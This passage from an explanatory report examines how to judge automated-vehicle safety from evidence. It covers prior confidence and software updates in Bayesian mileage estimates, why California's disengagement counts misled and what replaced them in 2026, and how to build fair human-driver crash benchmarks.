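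It also requires more miles when the claim is close to the goal, unless the prior confidence already reaches the required 95%. An assessor with 90% prior confidence needs more miles when the claimed bound is less than about a third above the goal, because a car at the goal and a car just above the bound then have nearly the same chance of a clean record. She can never support a claim stricter than the goal, since her initial beliefs allow for a car that only just meets it.

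The distances are practical for milder requirements. Zhao and colleagues consider vehicles on farms or industrial sites, where the goal might be one failure in 10,000 miles and the claim to be supported one in 1,000. With 90% prior confidence that the vehicle meets the goal, about 830 failure-free miles would be enough to support the claim, compared with about 3,000 under the rule of three.

The saving disappears if the car kills someone. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, the 90% confident assessor then needs about 1.6 billion miles with one death to support the claim that 69 million miles without a death would have supported. The least favourable prior now puts her confidence at the floor, where a death is almost impossible, so the death counts heavily against her belief that the car meets the goal. If she sets the floor at one death in 100 billion miles instead of one in a quadrillion, the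 distance falls to about 710 million. The choice of floor made no difference before the death, but now the lower floor more than doubles the required distance, and she can estimate the floor only roughly from records of mechanical failures.

In Zhao and colleagues' largest example, with 43 deaths, supporting a bound 20% below the human rate takes 79 billion miles, compared with 6.4 billion under a uniform prior. They compare this with Kalra and Paddock's 5 billion, but that is the distance needed for the easier claim that a car with a death rate 20% below the human rate is better than human drivers at all. The 79 billion also depends heavily on the floor, and after 43 deaths few assessors would still hold the calculation's prior belief.

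Zhao and colleagues also warn against choosing a conservative prior by instinct. The least favourable prior for a bound on the rate differs from the least favourable prior for the expected rate, so an assessor who uses one in place of the other will get an answer that is too optimistic.

### Where the starting confidence comes from

If prior confidence can cut the miles by three quarters, it needs as much scrutiny as the miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from failure-free simulation, or from verifying the car's simple safety subsystems. For the subsystems, an assessor could ask what fraction of similar systems, verified in the same way, later turned out to be free of faults.

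Littlewood and Strigini had already calculated how much confidence such a track record justifies. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would therefore justify 90% confidence in the ninth. But success in the example means a death rate a hundredth of the human rate, and one earlier car would need 27.5 billion failure-free miles to show this by driving alone. Each new car must also be similar enough to the earlier ones, and software engineers have no accepted measure of similarity.

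Almost two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini reviewed the problem in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found this part largely unchanged. Nobody was collecting evidence on how often formally "proved" properties turned out to be false. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the assessor then has to allow for doubt about the simulator and the program that judges the results. Littlewood and Strigini also clarified that the 1993 paper, contrary to a common reading, had set no fixed limit on the failure rates an assessor can support, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

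Developers usually bring such evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) compares this with how engineers justify a skyscraper. They cannot test a hundred copies of the building, so they argue from the design that it will withstand the forces they expect. For a car, the argument has to connect the software's specification, the behaviour of sensors and brakes, and assumptions about other road users, and a gap anywhere in it weakens the conclusion.

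California's 2026 rules require a manufacturer to provide a comprehensive description of its safety case, including the standards and methods it applied and how its evidence supports the argument, according to the state Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons*. The manufacturer does not have to submit all the evidence, which may be highly technical and voluminous. The department prescribes no single standard because it recognises none that covers the whole of an automated driving system. It also removed the word "completed" from its definition of a safety case, because manufacturers must keep refining the case throughout the system's life.

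Jackson and colleagues say that the strength of a safety case depends on the quality of its argument and on how far it convinces experts, and they concede that it lacks the scientific basis of statistical testing. A safety case does not produce a number like 90%, so someone still has to turn the experts' judgement into a prior, and even a small remaining doubt can dominate the result. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) gives an example in which 90% of new airliner types have an accident probability of at most one in 10 million per flight and the other 10% have a probability of one in 100. A passenger on a newly certified type then faces a risk of about one in 1,000 per flight, almost all of it from the 10%.

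More evidence for the main claim would reduce the 10% chance that it is wrong, but Strigini also recommends a backup claim, a weaker bound that would hold even if the main claim were wrong. If the risk on a bad type were at most one in 10,000, the passenger's risk would fall to about one in 100,000. For a car, a simple emergency-braking system might support such a claim if it works independently of the software that failed.

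Engineers can verify a backup system only if it is small. Jackson and colleagues cite an operating-system kernel of 10,000 lines whose proof of correctness took 200,000 lines and 25 to 30 person-years. A monitor that has to interpret camera images or laser measurements soon becomes too complex to verify. In their design, the main software must therefore submit a certificate with each proposed action, containing signed sensor readings as evidence that the action is safe. The monitor only checks the certificate, for instance that enough laser readings show a clear path ahead. They tried the design on a race car and formally verified a version for laser measurements.

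### Does a software update restart the count?

The calculations so far assume that the car stays the same throughout the test. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argue that this requirement makes testing by mileage hopeless. The three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and proposed a set of formal driving rules instead.

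Their technical result concerns a car that has an accident with probability p in each hour of driving. If testers observe it for 1/p hours, long enough to expect one accident, the chance that they see none is at least 13.5%, provided that p is below 0.1. This bound is deliberately loose, and for rare accidents the chance is close to 37%. Testers who rely only on the driving record will therefore often fail to distinguish this car from one that never has accidents. The result agrees with the rule of three, since reducing the 37% to 5% takes 3/p hours.

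"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" puts the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours, which at 30 miles an hour gives 30 million miles of testing. That is about a ninth of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, because the paper uses a death rate per mile, p, that is about three times too high and requires only 1/p miles, where Kalra and Paddock require about 3/p. But the paper also argues that the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer than human drivers, which raises its requirement to 30 billion miles.

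They then suppose that a developer changes one line of the planning software, which decides how the car should move. They write that the testing "must start all over again", because nobody can know whether the change has introduced a new failure. Jackson and colleagues also hold that code changes invalidate the statistical evidence. If this were strictly true, a company that updated its cars every week would have to complete the whole test within the week. Driving 275 million miles in a week at the speed of Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet would take about 65,000 cars running around the clock.

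The argument applies differently to perception and planning software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that developers can check new perception software against recorded sensor data, because that data does not depend much on what the car does. Planning software affects other drivers, who may brake or swerve in response, so old recordings cannot show how they would have reacted to a new version.

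For planning software, a clean record of the old version cannot prove the new one safe. But restarting the count from zero also assumes that the old version's record provides no evidence about the new one. That is implausible for one changed line in a large program, and much more plausible for a newly trained driving model. An assessor needs a defensible way to count part of the old evidence.

### Extrapolating from earlier fixes

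Hars is optimistic about updates because, when one car crashes, the developer can correct the fault in the whole fleet. Each failure therefore tends to lower the failure rate, and the company can ground every car at once if the rate turns out to be too high. Reliability-growth models are used to estimate how the failure rate falls as faults are fixed. The tester records how long the software ran before each failure and fix, fits a curve to these intervals, and extrapolates to predict the next interval.

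Littlewood and Strigini applied such a model to a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew only 3.6-fold. They argue that returns diminish because testing reveals the faults that cause failures most often first, so the remaining ones are harder to find and less worth fixing. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

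Growth models can forecast frequent events well. Zhao and colleagues (2019) fitted eight of them to 528 disengagements, or switches from automated to human driving, that Waymo reported over 51 months. The models' forecasts differed, and most were systematically too optimistic or too pessimistic. Correcting each model for its past errors brought the forecasts closer together. Zhao and colleagues then estimated a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. Waymo had published only monthly totals, so the researchers placed the events at random within each month.

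They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe. A model fitted to past updates can only assume that the latest one continues the trend. If that update has made the car far worse, the forecast will not change until the next failure, which for deaths could be tens of millions of miles later. Littlewood and Strigini found that most models assume perfect fixes or average out the setbacks, although the harm from a bad fix has no upper limit. For some large systems, reliability eventually levelled off, and a further fix was as likely to make the software worse as better.

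Zhao and colleagues (2025) warn that even a generally accurate growth model can occasionally be seriously wrong, especially for highly reliable software. The 2020 paper suggests using a growth model only to supply the prior for conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor would need a reliable series of hazardous events and a model whose predictions made with 99% confidence had been right about 99% of the time. Researchers have rarely checked growth models at such high confidence.

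### Carrying old miles over

An assessor could also count the old version's miles at a discount, adding only a fraction of them to b in the gamma model. If the old version drove 200 million miles without a death and she counts half, the new version needs 175 million miles of its own under a uniform prior instead of 275 million. She can't tell from the driving record whether to count half or a tenth. The discount is her judgment of how much the update changed, and she would have to defend it.

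Zhao and colleagues (2020) replace the discount with the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old, because this confidence is easier to discuss. Regulators already use informal versions of this idea. A new European railway system may have to be "globally at least equivalent" to an earlier one, and the term for medical devices is "substantially equivalent".

The method again looks for the least favourable prior, this time over the rates of both versions together. In the example, the assessor was 90% confident that the old version met the goal of a hundredth of the human death rate, and that version has driven the 69 million clean miles she needed to be 95% sure that it was at least as safe as a human driver. To make the same claim for the new version, she needs

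- no further miles if she is certain that it is no worse than the old one;
- about 19 million miles without a death if she is 99% confident;
- about 170 million if she is 80% confident.

Because there is no limit to the harm an update can do, the least favourable prior assigns her 1% doubt to the case in which the old version was almost perfect and the new one is slightly worse than a human driver. Clean miles by the old version are no evidence against that case, so only new miles can reduce her doubt. A longer record for the old version can still make up for a doubt of 1%. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, the new version would need no miles if the old one had driven about 93 million clean miles instead of 69 million. A doubt of 20% is too large to make up for in this way, and the new version would need at least 160 million miles however far the old one had driven.

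An extremely long record can even increase the miles required after an update. At 99% confidence, this begins after about 14 billion clean miles, when the record suggests that the old version was much better than its goal. The assessor then has to take more seriously the possibility that the old version was almost perfect and the update made it worse.

The 170 million miles exceed the 69 million that a new car with a 90% prior of its own would need, because the assessor has no such prior for the new version. She knows only that it is probably no worse than the old one, so she is less confident in it than she was in the old version at the start. She may need fewer miles if she can justify a separate safety case for the new version and assess it afresh, but Zhao and colleagues caution against discarding what she already knows.

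The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city, with the two cities in place of the two versions. The assessor needs confidence that the new roads are no more dangerous for this car, and she can use human crash rates and traffic data from both cities. For an update, she has no such outside comparison and has to rely on the developer's own tests.

Zhao and colleagues name several possible sources of confidence in an update, including accelerated testing in simulators before release, libraries of regression tests that check whether the software still handles situations it handled before, and limits on what the machine-learning parts may learn. Jackson and colleagues' monitor could also help because it stays the same when the main software changes, but the assessor would have to assume that the monitor catches the new software's errors as reliably as it caught the old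 software's.

The developer's record of past updates is much weaker support. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for track records, 99% confidence that a new update is no worse would require 98 earlier updates, all known to have left the car no worse. A company releasing one update a week would reach 98 in under two years, but it would take hundreds of millions of miles to establish by counting deaths that even one of them had done no harm.

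## What do disengagement counts show?

Disengagements are much more common than deaths or injuries, so even a small test fleet can count them. Waymo's test cars in California had about 76 per million miles in 2019. For about a decade, California required companies testing automated cars on its roads to report disengagements, and the counts became the usual way to judge which company was ahead.

### What the companies had to report

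The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began its programme for testing autonomous cars with a person in the driver's seat who could take control in 2014. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) describes the yearly reports. Each company listed the date, place, vehicle and cause of each disengagement, and the miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month. Before December 2017, companies gave only monthly totals of disengagements. Companies reported collisions separately, within 10 days.

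A disengagement began when the software detected a fault and handed over control, or when the test driver decided it was unsafe to let the car continue. The driver had a moment to guess what the car was about to do, and once she took over, nobody could see what it would have done.

The company then decided whether the event met the state's definition, which covered technical failures and situations in which the driver had to take over to operate the car safely. It also described the cause in its own words. The DMV could ask for more detail, and The Drive reported that the agency asked eight companies to clarify their 2017 reports. In its clarification, Waymo admitted that one of its cars had missed a "no right turn on red" signal.

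### From report to ranking

Dividing a company's miles by its disengagements gives one number that is easy to compare. The figures below for the two leading companies come from Waymo, VentureBeat, Claims Journal (2020) and The Robot Report (2021).

| Year | Waymo, miles per disengagement | Cruise, miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 11,017 | 5,205 |
| 2019 | 13,219 | 12,221 |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 28,520 |

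In 2019, Waymo had 0.076 disengagements per 1,000 miles and Cruise had 0.082. Automotive World compared these rates with Lyft's 38.8 and asked whether Lyft's cars were therefore less safe. Other outlets were less careful. The Robot Report called Waymo and Cruise "the leaders in the clubhouse", and Harris wrote in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* that a self-driving car had "failed about every 3 hours" in California.

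A DMV spokesman told Claims Journal that disengagement reports were not meant for comparing companies or drawing broad conclusions about their technology. When Waymo announced its 2018 figure, it wrote that a lower rate showed its cars were getting better at handling a wide variety of situations. A year later, it wrote on Twitter that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into what its system could do.

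The order of the top two companies meant little even if every disengagement was a genuine failure. Waymo's 2019 rate was based on about 110 disengagements and Cruise's on 68. Random variation in counts of that size is typically about 10% and 12% respectively, which could easily account for the 8% difference between the rates. In 2020 the counts were 21 and 27, and two more takeovers in Waymo's cars would have put Cruise first.

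Very short records are even less informative. Tesla reported one autonomous trip of 12 miles for 2019, with no disengagements. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on the disengagement rate is one every four miles.

### Why a better figure need not mean a safer car

Many takeovers prevent nothing, because companies train their test drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief technology officer, made this point in a blog post in January 2020. Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* quotes him comparing such takeovers to a passenger's urge to grab the wheel when something on the road alarms them. Cruise's drivers also took over as a courtesy to other motorists. GM Authority (2020) also quotes Vogt as writing that even an attentive and well-trained driver can hardly avoid touching the wheel in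 sufficiently complex surroundings.

The software can be overcautious too. Brad Templeton explains in *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*, on his website 4brad, that modern software constantly checks itself. When a check fails, most programs log a warning or pass the problem to code that usually deals with it, but a car under test may hand control to the driver as a precaution. A developer who adds more checks could therefore record more disengagements even if the car drives exactly as before.

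Companies also counted different things. According to Templeton, Apple reported every kind of disengagement for the first half of 2018, including ordinary software warnings, and only the significant ones after that. Its average then rose from about one mile per disengagement in 2018 to 118 in 2019, and nobody outside Apple can tell how much of the rise came from better cars. In a 2020 article, the law firm Fenwick found a similar problem in how companies described causes. Several companies wrote "perception discrepancy", which could mean anything from a precaution to an extremely dangerous malfunction. Toyota's research institute described nearly all of its disengagements as "proactive", which gave readers almost no information.

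Some companies replayed takeovers in a simulator and reported only those they thought mattered. On his blog Safe Autonomy, Koopman accepts leaving out a takeover if the car would have passed a pedestrian with 10 or 20 feet to spare. But a company that reports only simulated collisions would also leave out a takeover where the car would have missed the pedestrian by one inch, which he thinks should count.

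Disengagement rates depend at least as much on the difficulty of the roads as on the quality of the car. Koopman contrasts circling an empty block at four in the morning with crossing all 446 of Pittsburgh's bridges in a blizzard. A company that starts driving in rain will probably see its disengagement rate rise even though it is making progress. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in self-driving cars, says in Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports* that he could look good by registering in California and never testing there, and even better by driving plenty of easy freeway miles in the state and doing his real testing elsewhere.

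Koopman's most serious objection to disengagement counts is that they can discourage test drivers from taking over early. During a road test, the driver is the main protection for everyone nearby, and she works best if she takes over early. But a company that tells its drivers to be extra quick reports more disengagements than one that tells them to give the car more leeway. He describes a hypothetical driver who lets the car run a red light late at night because no one is around and her employer wants good numbers. Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving team before he ran the developer Aurora, told Claims Journal that drivers might hesitate because they felt this pressure. Neither of them claims to have measured how often this happens.

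Many takeovers that look necessary do not prevent a crash. Templeton lists what replaying a takeover can reveal, from a driver's needless worry to a car that blocks traffic, weaves out of an empty lane or hits something. Human drivers often drift out of their lanes and look away from the road, mostly without consequence. If all of Waymo's disengagements in 2019 had prevented crashes, its cars would otherwise have crashed about 40 times as often as human drivers have reported crashes.

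Conversely, in some crashes no takeover could have helped. Fenwick counted 24 collision reports in California in the first part of 2020. Most of the collisions happened in autonomous mode, and in almost all of them another vehicle hit the automated car from behind.

Finally, a count of test drivers' takeovers misses events such as a rider-only car getting confused and stopping in the road, because the car has no test driver to take over. If a company removes the drivers from the streets its cars know best, only its newer or harder driving stays in the count, so its figure could worsen even as its fleet improves.

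### A riskier fleet with a better score

Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles on the same roads. The first tells its drivers to take over whenever they have any doubt, and the second tells them to take over only when they are sure they need to.

| Over 100,000 miles | Cautious drivers | Hesitant drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Situations that will end in a crash unless the driver acts | 2 | 10 |
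| Takeovers that prevent a crash | 2 | 8 |
| Crashes | 0 | 2 |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 38 | 2 |
| All takeovers | 40 | 10 |
| Miles per disengagement | 2,500 | 10,000 |

The second company's figure is four times better, but its cars get into dangerous situations five times as often, and two of them crashed during the test. The first company could beat that figure without changing any software. If its drivers stopped making 36 of their 38 unnecessary takeovers, its figure would rise to 25,000 miles per disengagement, but drivers who had learned to wait might also miss one of the two dangerous situations.

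Replaying each takeover in simulation would rank the fleets correctly, showing that takeovers prevented 2 crashes in the first fleet and 8 in the second. Adding the two crashes that happened, both in the second fleet, gives the true totals of 2 and 10. But the replay relies on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted, and the company running it has an interest in the result.

Counting only the dangerous takeovers also brings back the problem of small counts, which disengagements seemed to solve. A count of 40 typically varies by about 16%, whereas a count of 2 varies by about 70%. The better a company filters out the other takeovers, the fewer events it has left and the more miles it needs to estimate their rate.

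### Following one developer over time

Disengagement counts are easiest to defend when a developer uses them to track its own progress. If the roads, drivers' instructions and reporting rules stay the same, most distortions affect each year's figure equally. Unnecessary takeovers then raise the counts without creating a false trend, as long as they remain a steady share of disengagements. Koopman himself accepts that disengagements may be useful in some parts of an engineering process.

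Disengagements are also frequent enough for precise estimates. Waymo had about 110 in 1.45 million miles in 2019, enough to estimate its rate to within about 19%. Estimating a death rate that precisely would take billions of miles.

Waymo's disengagement rate fell from 0.18 per 1,000 miles in 2017 to 0.09 in 2018, a drop too large to attribute to chance. The company said it was seeking out difficult places. If so, the drop understates the improvement, but this cannot be confirmed from the count alone.

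Hong and colleagues used the reports in this way, fitting a separate trend for each of four companies. Their data cover the two years from December 2017.

| Company | Cars | Miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2.71 million | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 304 | 1.28 million | 154 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 191,000 | 43 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 32 | 98,000 | 58 | 0.593 |

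Their Poisson model allows the disengagement rate per mile to change over time. For each car, it multiplies the rate on a given day by the miles driven that day, so a month with many miles and many disengagements does not look like a decline in reliability. The companies reported miles only by month, so the researchers spread them evenly over the days. They fitted three standard reliability-growth curves and, to check whether these were adequate, a flexible curve that can follow almost any pattern. The model also allows some cars in a fleet to be more prone to disengagements than others.

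Zhao and colleagues (2025) summarise the result as a falling trend in disengagements, which they treat as evidence that the cars were becoming more reliable. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, attribute this improvement to only some of the manufacturers. They note that field records often vary more than a Poisson model predicts, partly because events depend on one another, and widen the margins of error to allow for this.

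The model adjusts for how far the cars drove, but not for where they drove or what their drivers had been told. This matters for Cruise, whose average rose from 7,635 miles per disengagement in the first half of 2019 to 20,110 in the second, within the two years that Hong and colleagues analysed. According to VentureBeat, Cruise attributed the change to both upgrades and revised testing procedures. The change is much too large to be luck, but we can't tell from the reports how much of it came from the procedures.

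The written descriptions can be used to study the causes of disengagements without relying on rates. U.S. DOT's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) presents a first classification of these causes, based on the California reports, as a step towards finding out what limits the safety of automated vehicles. Vague descriptions weaken this work too. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in autonomous vehicles, told Claims Journal that some of the industry's complaints seemed disingenuous because companies did not adequately explain the circumstances of each disengagement.

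### What replaced the reports in 2026

The California DMV's earlier proposal, as Mondaq summarised it, would have made disengagement reports monthly and added several other measures. The industry opposed this, arguing that disengagements had the least to do with safety of all the proposed measures. The DMV agreed and dropped the reports from the rules it adopted in April 2026. It wrote in its statement of reasons that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", since drivers often take over for voluntary or routine reasons.

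Koopman had also urged the state to drop them, but mainly because he feared that the pressure for good numbers would make road tests more dangerous. He wanted measures of how safely the companies conducted their tests. The new rules require three kinds of event report:

- **Takeovers after a system failure**, in tests with a driver. The driver must have taken over because a malfunction or degradation kept the ADS from driving reliably.
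- **Immobilisations**, for cars without a driver. The report includes the speed limit of the road and any intervention by a human driver, in the car or remotely.
- **Hard braking**, on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles an hour. The car must lose at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles an hour) while braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.

Companies must also report their autonomous test miles every month. They had 120 days after the rules took effect to set up the new reports.

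Precautionary takeovers no longer count, so a test driver has less reason to hesitate. But the company must decide whether a system failure caused the takeover, and it has a reason to call doubtful cases precautionary. The definition may also leave out the errors that matter most. The California DMV's draft refers to a malfunction that prevents reliable driving "on a sustained basis". A car that briefly misjudges a cyclist's path while every component works as designed does not obviously fit that description. However, the list of causes for these reports includes the actions of other road users, which suggests a broader reading. Much will depend on how companies and the DMV interpret the term.

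Police officers now provide a check that the companies do not control. According to Inside Global Tech, officers have been able to issue a notice since July 2026, but only when they see an automated vehicle apparently break a traffic law.

Immobilisations and hard braking have problems similar to those of disengagements. Stopping is often the safest response when a car's software is uncertain what to do, and a car that drives on in the same situation generates no immobilisation report. Hard braking can be the right response to a child in the road, and a car that fails to detect the child does not brake. The DMV raised its threshold for hard braking partly because reports of harmless manoeuvres could mislead the public. The limit of 35 miles an hour also excludes many of the slower streets where pedestrians are most common.

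Frequent events like these still matter because the mileage the state requires is small. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a maker of ordinary cars must complete 50,000 test miles with a driver and another 50,000 without one before applying for commercial deployment. Human drivers average about 0.09 reported crashes per 50,000 miles. A car that crashed ten times as often would still have a 39% chance of completing a given phase without a crash.

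Analysts can use the monthly mileage reports to calculate rates for the new measures, but the DMV's statement describes the mileage only as totals for each type of permit. Because the event reports give coordinates to four decimal places, an analyst will know almost exactly where a car braked hard, but the totals won't show how many miles the fleet drove on similar streets. A company that tests on easy roads will therefore still tend to have a better rate.

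## Is the number of crashes per million miles a fair measure?

Once a company removes the test driver, it has no takeovers left to count, and analysts judge the fleet mainly by its crashes per million miles. A crash is much closer to harm than a takeover is, and the company cannot change the count by giving its drivers different instructions. But errors can enter when analysts count the crashes, when they divide by the miles, and when they compare the result with human drivers. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) ranks such comparisons above raw crash reports as evidence, but cautions that dividing by miles is not enough if the benchmark, the places or the driving conditions do not match.

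### Crashes that never reach the police

NHTSA requires ADS operators to report any physical contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. Benchmarks for human drivers mostly come from police records, and Waymo cites NHTSA estimates that drivers do not report 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes to the police. A fleet that had property-damage crashes as often as human drivers would therefore appear to have them 2.5 times as often when compared with police records.

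To correct for unreported crashes, the analyst divides the police figure by the share of crashes reported to police. For injury crashes that share is 68%, which raises the human rate by 47%. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles with the correction and about 2.56 without it. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 82% below the corrected benchmark and 74% below the uncorrected one. Waymo says its cars had avoided roughly 840 injury crashes by June 2026, and about 330 of those depend on the correction.

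A reduction this large remains with or without the correction for under-reporting, but a smaller one might not. A fleet with an injury rate 20% below the corrected benchmark would be 18% above the uncorrected one. The correction is also uncertain. It is based on police and insurance data and a national telephone survey, and Waymo concedes that the correction has no straightforward confidence interval and that under-reporting may differ between cities.

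The uncertainty is greater for property-damage crashes. Waymo gives the share that go unreported as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, so correcting for them would multiply the police-reported rate by 2.5 or 3.3. A fleet with 2.8 times the police-reported rate would have a crash rate 12% higher than human drivers by the first estimate and 15% lower by the second.

Analysts can avoid much of this problem by counting only crashes that are likely to be recorded for both human drivers and autonomous vehicles, such as those in which an airbag deploys. Waymo does not adjust the human figures for unreported airbag crashes or serious injuries, so any that human drivers fail to report make its cars look worse by comparison. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the speed of the vehicles involved changed by less than 1 mile an hour. These collisions usually leave dents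 and scratches, and there is no reliable figure for how often human drivers have them.

An injury count also depends on how many people are in the crash. Robotaxis drive empty between passengers, which lowers their injury rate even if they crash just as often. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that its figures for airbag deployments, which happen whether or not anyone is aboard, show a similar reduction.

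### Miles that differ in danger

NHTSA does not require companies to publish their miles, and even when a company does, the total can mislead because it doesn't show where the miles were driven. Suppose human drivers crash 3 times per million miles in a county's quiet district and 9 times in its busy one. They split their miles equally between the two, so the county average is 6. An ADS fleet drives mostly in the quiet district at first and mostly in the busy one later, and crashes 5 times per million miles in both periods. Its rate is below the county average both times, but human drivers with the same mix of miles would have crashed less often in the first period than in the second.

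| | Early service | Later service |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the fleet's miles in the busy district | 10% | 80% |
| Human crash rate for the same mixture of miles | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Fleet compared with the county average | 17% lower | 17% lower |
| Fleet compared with the same mixture | 39% higher | 36% lower |

Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, apply this kind of spatial reweighting to real cities. They divide each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres. For each cell, they divide the human crashes in police records by the human miles estimated from traffic counts. They then average the cells' crash rates, giving each cell as much weight as the ADS fleet's miles in it:

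benchmark = (m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + …) / (m₁ + m₂ + …)

Here m is the fleet's mileage in a cell and r is the human crash rate there. The result is the crash rate we would expect of human drivers if they spread their miles over the county as the fleet does.

The team used 21.9 million rider-only miles that Waymo's cars drove up to June 2024. In San Francisco, the reweighting raised the human rate from 5.86 to 8.08 police-reported crashes per million miles, a factor of 1.38. The factor was below 1 at first, when the fleet drove mainly in the Sunset district in the southwest, and levelled off after the service spread to the northeast. In the Phoenix area, it was 1.01 for an older fleet confined to the suburb of Chandler and 1.14 for the newer fleet, which also drove downtown.

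Comparing Waymo with the county average would therefore have made it look too safe at first and not safe enough later. All five team members worked for Waymo, and the adjustment now favours the company. However, the crash and traffic data are public, and Waymo publishes its miles by cell, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

Crash rates also vary by time of day. Waymo's cars drove 40% of their San Francisco miles between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24% for human drivers in 2016. Human drivers had about 25% more police-reported crashes per mile in those hours than over the whole day. Adjusting for time of day alone raised the human benchmark by 7% for police-reported crashes and 16% for airbag crashes, but lowered it by 2% for fatal ones, with a wide margin of error.

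Chen and colleagues could not adjust for place and time together because they had no mileage data for human drivers broken down by both. Multiplying the two factors would assume that the ratio of night to daytime risk is the same in every district. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues have since built benchmarks by hour and weekday from a new source of mileage data, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*.

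The method also treats all miles within a cell as alike, though a cell can contain both a dangerous junction and a quiet side street. Larger cells would hide more of these differences and pull the benchmark back towards the county average. The traffic data omit many local roads. Freeways need their own benchmark, and in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues calculate it separately from the one for surface streets.

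### Which human drivers, and which crashes?

A human crash rate can count crashes or crashed vehicles, and analysts often confuse the two. Waymo illustrates the difference with two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There was one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed once in 100 miles. An ADS operator counts the crashes its own cars are in, so it would record one crash per 100 miles. Compared with the human rate of one crash per 200 miles, it would look twice as dangerous although it did no worse.

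In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark of 190 crashes per 100 million miles counts crashes, so it is too strict for a fleet that counts its own crashed vehicles. Counting crashed vehicles in the benchmark would reduce the distance a fleet must drive without a crash to match human drivers from 1.6 million miles to about 0.9 million. Scanlon and colleagues point out that death rates have a similar problem, because they count the people killed and not the vehicles in fatal crashes.

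The analyst must also decide which human drivers to use for comparison. Waymo compares its cars with everyone driving passenger vehicles in the same areas, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This is the right benchmark for estimating how crashes would change if robotaxis replaced a typical mix of human driving, but it is too lenient for judging whether a robotaxi drives as well as a careful person, which many passengers would expect.

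A benchmark for careful drivers is hard to build because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. Scanlon and colleagues describe an attempt by Goodall, who scaled down the overall crash rate using estimates of how much riskier it is to drive impaired or inattentive. Those estimates came from studies that record people's everyday driving. The result is only a proxy, and it is affected by errors in both the crash rate and the risk estimates.

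Newer cars are easier to isolate, because insurers know the model year. A study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo found that Waymo's property-damage claims were 88% below those of all human-driven cars and 86% below those of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. By those figures, the newer cars had roughly 15% fewer claims than the average car. The choice of benchmark hardly affects a reduction of 88%, but a fleet with 10% fewer claims than the average car would probably have more than the newer cars.

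Insurance claims can also be used to count only the crashes a vehicle helped to cause, since liability depends on responsibility. Waymo's crash rates instead include every crash in which one of its cars is hit in traffic, whoever was at fault, because fault is a legal question. This counts a crash against a robotaxi even when another driver runs into it from behind at a red light, which the robotaxi could do little to prevent. But if robotaxis brake in ways that surprise the drivers behind them, a count based on fault could miss the problem, since those drivers will usually get the blame.

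### The RAVE checklist

With so many choices, two competent analysts can reach different results from the same crashes. *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen recommendations for studies that compare an ADS with a benchmark. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. The recommendations grew out of a meeting in Washington in January 2024. Seven of the fifteen authors worked for developers of automated vehicles, and the others came from universities, insurers and research institutes, including the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). IIHS's *Researchers collaborate on best practices for automation research* (2024) describes the checklist as useful both to researchers and to readers judging the quality of studies.

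Researchers should compare the same kinds of crashes, under matching driving conditions and in the same units. They should prefer outcomes they can observe directly, and state the statistical uncertainty. If they cannot remove a bias, they should repeat the analysis under different assumptions or choose the assumption that makes the automated driving system look worse.

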